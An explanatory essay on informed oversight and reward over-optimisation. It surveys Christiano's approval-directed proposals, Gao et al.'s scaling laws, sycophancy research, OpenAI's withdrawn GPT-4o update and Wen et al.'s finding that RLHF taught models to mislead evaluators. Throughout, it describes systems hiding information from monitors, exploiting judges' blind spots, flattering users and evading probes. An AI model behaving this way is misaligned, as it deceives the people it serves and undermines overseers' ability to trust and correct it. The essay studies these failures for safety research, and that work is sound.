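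The overseer could instead approve of actions because similar ones have worked before, but then he depends on his own measure of whether they worked. In Christiano's example, a system defends a computer network and earns a reward when the overseer sees no sign of an attack. It can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them. Watching every bit that crosses the network won't help the overseer if he doesn't know which bits matter.

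The rule is also hard to apply, because the overseer understands only some of the consequences of any action. People accept this risk in their own decisions, but they usually know why they expect their plans to work. Training searches through many actions for ones that score well, so it is more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

### Looking at how the system chose

The most direct remedy is to show the overseer how the system produced its output. Some neural networks use an *attention* mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of their input than to others. If the network attended to one painting while it drew, developers can show the overseer that painting, so he makes one comparison instead of a million. Identifying the painting is much harder if the network memorised it during training, because the information is then spread across the network's parameters.

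jessicat points out that this remedy requires the overseer to understand the internal design of the system, and would prefer a method that works for many designs. Taylor et al. reviewed methods that explain a network's decision by testing how its output responds to changes in its input. They considered it unclear whether such methods would work for highly capable systems.

Christiano hopes that the same transparency would protect the overseer from his own blind spots. If the overseer could see that the system chose a phrase because it appeals to one of his biases, he could correct for the bias. But the system could exploit a bias without intending to. Training could favour a line of reasoning because it happens to trigger an error in the overseer's judgement and so earns a high reward. The overseer would then find no attempt to fool him when he inspected that reasoning.

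An overseer can also read all of a system's output and still miss a message hidden in it. In *MONA*'s loan experiment, the system hid nationality in its summaries and the monitor didn't detect it. The monitor was not more capable than the system, so the experiment doesn't directly test Christiano's case, but it does show that training can give a system knowledge about its own outputs that its overseer lacks.

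### Explaining an action and getting it approved

Christiano also suggests training the system to explain itself by producing a report with each action to help the overseer judge it. For a novel, Taylor et al. suggest that the report could list the works the novel refers to or copies from. They don't know what form a report should take in general, since a list of books would reveal copying but not a hidden message. At the MIRI talk, the audience also asked whether the overseer could trust the report any more than the story.

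Even if the overseer can check a report, the system may have little reason to write a useful one. One of Christiano's suggestions is to reward the system for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the report is. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation can lower the rating, in which case the system has to choose between informing the overseer and getting its approval.

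The outcome depends on how developers measure informativeness. One natural measure is how far the report changes the overseer's rating. The table applies this measure to the earlier example, with w as the weight on informativeness.

| | Final rating | Change caused by the report | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough original, honest report | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Copy, with the source left out | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
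| Copy, with the source named | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8w |

If w is below 1, the system copies and hides the source. If w is above 1, it copies and confesses, because confessing gains more reward than copying loses. No value of w makes honest, original work the best choice. Developers could instead measure the share of relevant facts that the report includes, but they would need to know those facts already. They would also need to know them to make a complete report a condition for any reward.

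In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a different incentive. The overseer gets advice that has some chance of exposing a forbidden action, and if he catches the system, the penalty is larger the less likely he was to catch it. In the picture example, the advice could be one picture drawn at random from the million. It exposes a copy one time in a million, so the penalty is a million times the average penalty developers want. If that average is 1, a copy that would have earned 0.9 now has an expected reward of −0.1, so the system does better with an original, which earns 0.6.

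The proposal removes the need for an exhaustive search, but it only works if the system takes the penalty into account before ever receiving one. If training produced 100,000 copied pictures, the overseer would have about a 90% chance of catching none of them. Saunders therefore assumes that the system can model the reward scheme correctly. Mistakes by the overseer would be just as serious, because if he wrongly accused one original in a million, originals would also lose 1 on average and the advantage of honesty would disappear. Developers would also still need a set of advice that could expose any forbidden action, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

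### When the overseer knows what the system can't

An overseer's greater knowledge can also cause problems. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a system that has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. The system assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing, but assumes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer always rates the action that is actually best 1 and the others 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so the system crosses.

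This is reckless if a collapse is much worse than a delay. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.9 and a collapse is worth −100.

| | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, rated 1 if best and 0 if not | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Waiting, rated 1 if best and 0 if not | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Crossing, rated by its payoff | 1 | −100 | −0.01 |
| Waiting, rated by its payoff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

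With ratings of 1 and 0, the system crosses whenever the risk of collapse is below 50%. With ratings that match the payoffs, it crosses only when the risk is below about 0.1%.

Ratings of 1 and 0 also discourage the system from finding out more. Suppose it can inspect the bridge, which lowers the payoff by 0.02, then cross if the bridge is sound and wait if it isn't. This is the best plan, with an average payoff of 0.979. But the overseer already knows the condition of the bridge, so he sees every inspection as a waste and rates it 0.

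Comparisons made in hindsight have the same error. If the overseer looks up whether the bridge held and then picks the better of crossing and waiting, crossing wins 99 comparisons in 100. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores crossing higher by ln 99, or about 4.6, although crossing's average payoff is 0.91 lower. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 99% estimate more precise. An overseer who compared the two actions using only what the system knew would choose waiting every time. A lawyer who judged the tenant's letters after the case had closed could likewise prefer a reckless threat whenever the landlord happened to give in.

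### Before or after the outcome

Christiano proposes two changes and thinks the overseer should probably make both. The first is to rate an action highly only if it was the best choice given what the system knew, so driving across a bridge earns a high rating only when the system knows the bridge is safe. The second is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for being too cautious.

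To rate an action by what the system knew, the overseer has to work out what that was. He has to learn something the system knew, as he did with the copied picture, and also ignore anything he knows that the system didn't. Christiano notes that both are easier if the overseer understands what the system is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

Rating by the payoff doesn't require this, because good and bad luck average out over many cases. But the cases have to include the rare disasters. In 100 crossings with a 1% risk, there is a 37% chance that no bridge collapses. If none does, every crossing gets a rating of 1, and the system learns to cross. A graded comparison, in which the overseer says how much better one action turned out, has the same weakness.

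An overseer who rates an action in advance can account for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but only if he estimates the risk well. If he thought the bridge had a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapsing, he would value crossing at about 0.95 and wrongly prefer it to waiting. Outcomes can help correct such estimates, but ratings that depend on them can bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. An overseer could avoid some of this by learning from past outcomes to improve his forecasts, while still rating each new action before its outcome is known.

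### Why the system can't just copy the overseer

Even when the overseer already makes good decisions, imitating him can fail if the system is less skilled. Christiano gives the example of an overseer who stacks blocks quickly, and 99% of his towers stay up. The system is clumsier, so its tower falls whenever it stacks quickly. It would do better to stack slowly, but it can't learn that by imitation because the overseer never does it.

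Imitation can favour the fallen tower. One way to train an imitator uses a second network, the *discriminator*, which is trained to distinguish the overseer's attempts from the system's. The system is rewarded for attempts that the discriminator mistakes for the overseer's. The overseer never builds slowly, so the discriminator can always identify a slow tower as the system's. But 1% of his quick towers fall, so a quick tower that falls might be his. The system therefore gets a slightly higher reward for building quickly and failing than for building slowly and succeeding.

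The overseer could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one that suits the system may be harder than doing the task, because the overseer has to understand what the system can and can't do. Christiano has proposed "meeting halfway", in which the discriminator's output also helps the overseer act more like the system. He says this approach faces many challenges and may not work.

Inferring the overseer's aims from his behaviour has a related weakness. If he always builds towers that are both tall and stable, his behaviour doesn't show which quality he would choose if he couldn't have both. The clumsier system needs to know this because it can't always achieve both.

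Imitation doesn't solve the copying problem either. A discriminator may be no better than the overseer at detecting a copied picture. Developers can't help the discriminator by revealing how the system drew the picture, because that would show which pictures came from the system. MIRI leaves open how much smarter the discriminator would have to be than the imitator. Taylor et al. give an example of a discriminator that isn't smart enough. It can judge grammar but not content, so the system learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

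Direct judgement handles the tower better, because the overseer can prefer a slow tower that stands to a quick one that falls, even though he would never build slowly himself. But he has to consider how the system will carry on, not how he would. If he judged the first quickly placed block by whether he could finish the tower himself, he would expect success 99% of the time and approve. In the most cautious form of approval in *MONA*, the overseer judges actions in just this way. That is a sensible precaution when the system is more skilled than he is, but it misleads him when the system is less skilled.

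### Building a stronger overseer from the system

The discussion so far has assumed a stronger overseer. Christiano's main proposal for creating one is to have a person work with many copies of the current system. The person divides a hard question into easier parts, gives each part to a copy, and combines the answers. This step, which he calls *amplification*, should produce better judgements than one copy could make alone. Developers then train a new system on the team's judgements, use copies of it to form a stronger team, and repeat.

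Amplification works well for the copied picture if the main difficulty is the amount of work. At one second per comparison, a thousand copies could search a million pictures in about 17 minutes. Amplification would not help with the encrypted message, since a thousand copies without the private key can't read it either.

Being more capable than the new system also doesn't guarantee that the team knows what the system knows. Training fits the system to large amounts of data, and the system may pick up patterns that nobody on the team can describe. The team can study the same data, but Christiano thinks it is far from obvious that they would learn everything the system did. In his view, the overseer's greater capability has to include knowing every particular thing that the system knows.

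The team is also expensive. If one judgement costs ten times as much as one of the system's actions, the team has to judge fewer than one action in ten for oversight to cost less than running the system. During training, the other actions would need feedback from another source, such as a reward model fitted to the team's judgements, and that model would have less information than the team.

A faulty team may also train a faulty system, whose copies then join the next team. If each round had a 95% chance of preserving good judgement and no later team could repair a failure, judgement would have a 60% chance of still being good after ten rounds. Real teams might notice and fix some errors, as Christiano hopes, but they might also introduce errors that make later ones harder to see.

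One suggestion for catching such errors is to inspect the system repeatedly during training. If it changes gradually, an earlier version that the overseer still understands can help him examine the next. If he no longer understands the latest version, he can search backwards for the last one he did understand. By halving the range each time, he can search 1,024 saved versions in about ten checks. The overseer must also be able to tell when he has stopped understanding the system, and early on, people need tools good enough to inspect simple models without AI help.

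### Stronger models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, developers usually get a more capable judge by using another model, such as the GPT model that judged pairs for Olmo 3. A strong model can often spot a weak argument or a bug that a hurried contractor would miss. But if it reads only the finished replies, it lacks information about what the policy drew on to write them, just like the overseer with the copied picture.

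DeepSeek-V4 narrows this gap in one respect by also using the policy network as the judge, so anything the policy memorised in training is in the judge's parameters too. The judge still might not recognise which memory the policy used for a particular reply, and it is likely to share the policy's misconceptions. A separate judge may have different misconceptions, but AI judges also have measurable biases.

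In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask when an AI system with imperfectly aligned values is still good enough to justify delegating decisions to it. For an AI judge, accuracy matters as well as values. Suppose a person picks the better of two replies 75% of the time, while an AI judge picks it 95% of the time when it shares the person's standards and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The AI judge makes more correct choices overall than the person as long as their standards differ in fewer than 22% of cases.

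That comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that the mix of cases stays the same. Neither assumption is safe in training. A policy that learns from the judge will tend to produce more of the replies the judge overrates, so an AI judge that starts well below the 22% limit could end up above it.

People can check a strong judge on questions whose answers they know, but those checks are weak evidence of how well it judges the questions they need its help with. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate unaided. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats it as a key open question whether these methods will work well enough to ensure that an AI follows instructions even in situations where mistakes would be safe.

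### Delegating to a stronger predictor

A chatbot can still choose badly when its judge is a model that only makes predictions, which developers might use to avoid the problem of a judge's values. Suppose a very accurate predictor estimates how satisfied the tenant will look in a follow-up video call, and the chatbot sends the letter with the highest estimate. A letter that convinced the tenant the deposit was on its way would make them look satisfied whether or not the money ever arrived, so it could get the highest estimate even from a completely honest predictor.

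The predictor may well have inferred that the money won't arrive, because this helps it predict what happens in later calls. But the chatbot uses only the predicted smile. Christiano and others have proposed trying to extract the predictor's *latent knowledge*, meaning what it has inferred about the world beyond the observations it reports. This is informed oversight applied to the predictor. A model that only predicts can still be valuable without such a method, as long as nobody uses it to choose actions by searching for the best-looking prediction.

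An approval-directed system can face a similar risk if it predicts the wrong overseer. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines that developers specify the overseer incorrectly and get a different intelligent agent instead. That agent would have a reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the developers, because otherwise they would notice the mistake and replace the agent. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that the developers had the right overseer.

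Christiano doesn't think this is a major problem, since a failed description of one person is unlikely to describe a different person of similar intelligence by accident. He expects most such failures to be harmless. He is more concerned about systems that learn what the overseer approves of from examples alone. Someone else might insert false ratings into the data. The simplest rule that fits all the genuine ratings might also be something other than the overseer's judgement, such as a process that imitates the overseer's ratings in order to influence the system later. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't expose this process, because it would match those too.

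## What happens when training exploits the judge's mistakes

A judge that rates most replies correctly can still be a poor guide for training. Training raises the probability of the replies the judge rates highest, including some that are overrated. The more strongly training optimizes for high ratings, the more these overrated replies can affect the result.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the tenant's chatbot writes 100 replies and sends the one with the highest score. If we measure quality in standard deviations above the average reply, and each score is the reply's quality plus a random error of the same typical size, the winner's score averages 3.5 but its quality averages only 1.8. The difference comes from the judge's errors, because a reply is more likely to win if the judge overrated it.

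Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around 0, the expected quality of a reply is its score multiplied by

Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

which is one half in this example. With errors of this kind, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. Optimisation does real damage when the judge also has a blind spot. Suppose one reply in 1,000 cites an invented statute that the judge never checks. Such a reply always scores 10, but its true quality is −3.

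| Replies to choose from | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's quality, random errors only | Winner's score, with the blind spot | Winner's quality, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −3.0 |

When the judge has the blind spot, sending the reply it scores highest out of 1,000 is worse than sending one at random. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. Checking the judge on a few hundred random replies would probably miss the problem too. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

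### Reward models pushed too far

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model's scores and used the large model to measure true quality.

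True quality rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality closely followed

d (α − β d) for best-of-N sampling

d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it still held up to 60,000.

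Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues warn that their systems weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for systems that are.

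Methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of replies didn't cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the quality of the replies, so the curves might not reflect errors that GPT-4 shares with the training data.

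Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias updated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) with a 70-billion-parameter judge and tested how much adding comparisons helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used the best N for each one, up to 8,192. The peak gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship were exact, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about a quarter.

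Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so even a perfect learner can do no better than find the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the quality of the best reply rises very slowly as the number of replies grows. The data fit this rule well, but for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The experiment reweighted or selected existing replies instead of training a new policy.

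All of these studies treat a model's verdicts as the truth, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, but not how well the judge's verdicts match what people want.

### A preference for agreement

Human judges tend to like replies that agree with them, so training on their judgments can encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or argument more positive feedback if the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

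"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encourage sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped a reply win. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small advantage. If agreement raises a reply's win rate from 50% to 56%, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 can still multiply the odds that the model produces that reply rather than the other by 11.

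Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, using the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic replies to each. The preference model rated these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look up the facts, and the false replies were persuasive. Flattery doesn't explain their errors, because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

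Using this preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two forms of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased some forms. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

Later work attributes less sycophancy to preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, and concluded that it arises mainly in pre-training and in the stage where a model imitates example replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The evidence suggests that preference training can amplify sycophancy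 and often fails to remove it, but doesn't usually create it.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days after it finished releasing the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

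The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

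OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update largely because the users who tried it liked it. A trial that measures whether users like the replies misses the same problems as a reward based on that measure.

### People who approve more wrong answers

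Preference training can also make people worse at judging. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could earn more by judging correctly and didn't know whether an output came from before or after preference training.

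| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

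The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved them more often. On the questions, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. Each question had only two possible answers, and in the second row evaluators did worse than chance.

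More careful labels didn't prevent this. The reward model in the second row learned from people who had judged without a time limit. The reward for programs was deliberately cruder. Because evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

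### Blind spots in AI judges

Replacing hurried people with AI judges introduces different biases, such as the sensitivity to a reply's language and the preference for long answers described earlier. Training can exploit a preference for length. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised chatbots give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

An AI judge can also respond to instructions. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the Claude 2 preference model favoured less sycophantic replies. This improvement is easy to make, but it shows that a judge's standards can depend on the text it reads. The policy writes part of that text, so training might find wording that raises the score without improving the answer, though Sharma and colleagues did not test for this.

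A second AI judge may not expose such errors. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models are substantially correlated, which could make results from an AI judge misleading. For example, if both judges overrate long answers, a chatbot that learns to write longer ones will appear to improve on both judges' scores.

### Christiano's defence of maximising approval

In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers the danger of seeking the highest possible approval. He imagines a system that takes most of its actions without human involvement. An overseer reviews a small fraction of the actions before they happen, and the system chooses each action to maximize the approval it would get if reviewed. Christiano concedes that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that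 the overseer misunderstands, or an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In the worst case, merely viewing a proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and give an attacker control of the ratings.

His first reply is that the overseer approves actions, not outcomes. A system that maximises an outcome could look for perverse ways to achieve it anywhere in the world, whereas an approval-directed system can gain only from how the overseer judges its proposal. This narrows the problem, but reviewing an action in advance helps only if the overseer can recognise what is wrong with it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also approved individual answers, and training still exploited their mistakes.

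Christiano's second reply is that other AI systems can help. Equally powerful systems could raise objections or argue for alternatives while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker ones could look for flaws in the review process beforehand, which matters most for attacks that would do immediate, irreversible damage. In the invented-statute example, suppose such helpers expose nine in ten bad replies. The best of 1,000 replies then has an average quality of 1.8 instead of −1.1, but the best of 10,000 still averages −0.9. Imperfect help therefore raises the amount of optimisation that is safe, but doesn't remove the limit. It helps less if the helpers share the overseer's blind spots, or if training favours the tricks they miss.

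His third reply is that the overseer can also approve the system's internal steps, so the system won't search for ways to fool the overseer. But training can reward behavior that exploits the overseer's mistakes or biases even if the system never meant to exploit them. If the chatbot sometimes invents a statute by accident and the overseer rates those letters higher, training will strengthen the habit, even though there is no deceptive plan for the overseer to reject.

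Wen and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to detect such exploitation from a model's internal activity. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity. An earlier probe of this kind had detected almost perfectly when a model was writing the flawed programs that researchers had deliberately trained it to write. On Wen and colleagues' models, the method did no better than chance. Success at detecting planted deception may therefore not carry over to errors that arise in ordinary training, though the result doesn't prove that the models had no deceptive intent.

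Christiano concludes that he has no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval seems especially problematic, and that his safeguards are plausibly sufficient. Wen and colleagues' experiments are a mild counterexample to the first claim, since training made human review less reliable. They don't settle whether his safeguards are sufficient, because the evaluators had none of the AI help he proposes.

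### Whether comparisons resist exploitation

Comparing two replies cancels a judge's bias only when the bias affects both equally. If a judge overrates polished writing, the bias still matters when only one reply is polished, and the model learns to add polish from those pairs. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for replies that agree with the user in data made up entirely of comparisons, while OpenAI suspects a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings of single replies.

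How training uses the judge's verdict can matter more than whether the judge compares or scores. In the earlier example, one reply in 1,000 cites an invented statute and scores 10. If training maximises the score minus a KL penalty with β at 1, these replies make up 89% of the optimal policy's output. If the reward is instead the share of the reference policy's replies that a reply beats, and β is 0.1, they make up only 1%, while the policy's other replies improve about as much as before.

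The difference arises because win rates, as used in IPO, have an upper limit, so no reply can score far above the other good ones. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit. The limit doesn't help when a system picks the top reply from a large batch, because the bad reply still wins. If the bad reply beats every other reply, Christiano's minimax equilibrium contains only replies of that kind.

### Stopping before the peak

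The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the reward model's score without measurably improving true quality. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty helps only when developers choose its strength well, and they can't tell from the reward model's score where true quality peaks.

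Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who collects 100 times as many comparisons should therefore raise the limit by only about 4.6. The theory doesn't determine what limit to start from, so developers still need an independent check on quality.

More elaborate penalties don't always do better. Sriraman and Block note that in earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed the version with a chi-squared penalty, either giving better results or needing fewer samples.

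### Adding reward models and critics

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If four models make independent errors of the size in the first example, averaging their scores raises the quality of the best of 100 replies from 1.8 to 2.2. Taking the lowest of the four scores would stop a trick that inflates only one model's score. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such groups can reduce the harm from over-optimisation, including a study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that groups of reward models “mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking”. But models trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same mistake from the judge, and then neither the average nor the lowest score removes it.

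A critic who proposes an alternative can expose an error that the judge would otherwise miss. None of these experiments trained such a critic, but Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions gives some idea of how much one might help. The sycophantic reply nearly always beat a bare correction but usually lost to one that explained the mistake. A critic who can explain what is wrong may therefore be much more useful than one who only offers another answer. But the failure rate was still 45% on the hardest misconceptions, which suggests that critics will help least with these, even though the judge needs the most help there.

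A judge with a known bias can still be better than none. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to choose among 4,096 replies from a deliberately sycophantic model, which reduced sycophancy overall. For the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

### Collecting fresh judgements

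Developers can also keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a training run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain in quality increases by

β d log k

They did not test this estimate, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short. Taken literally, it implies that ten stages would raise the best achievable gain tenfold. Fresh judgements also wouldn't remove ordinary random errors like those in the first example.

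New judgements can correct a reward model's errors about what the judge prefers, but not the judge's own mistakes. If tenants like to hear that their deposit is safe, asking them again will produce the same preference. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings came from ChatGPT users, and the company still thinks the ratings probably amplified the sycophancy. After a model was trained on general chatbot preferences, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved about 70% of its wrong answers. If developers used those verdicts to train the next reward model, it would learn to reward the same errors.

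In response, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release reviews, and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.
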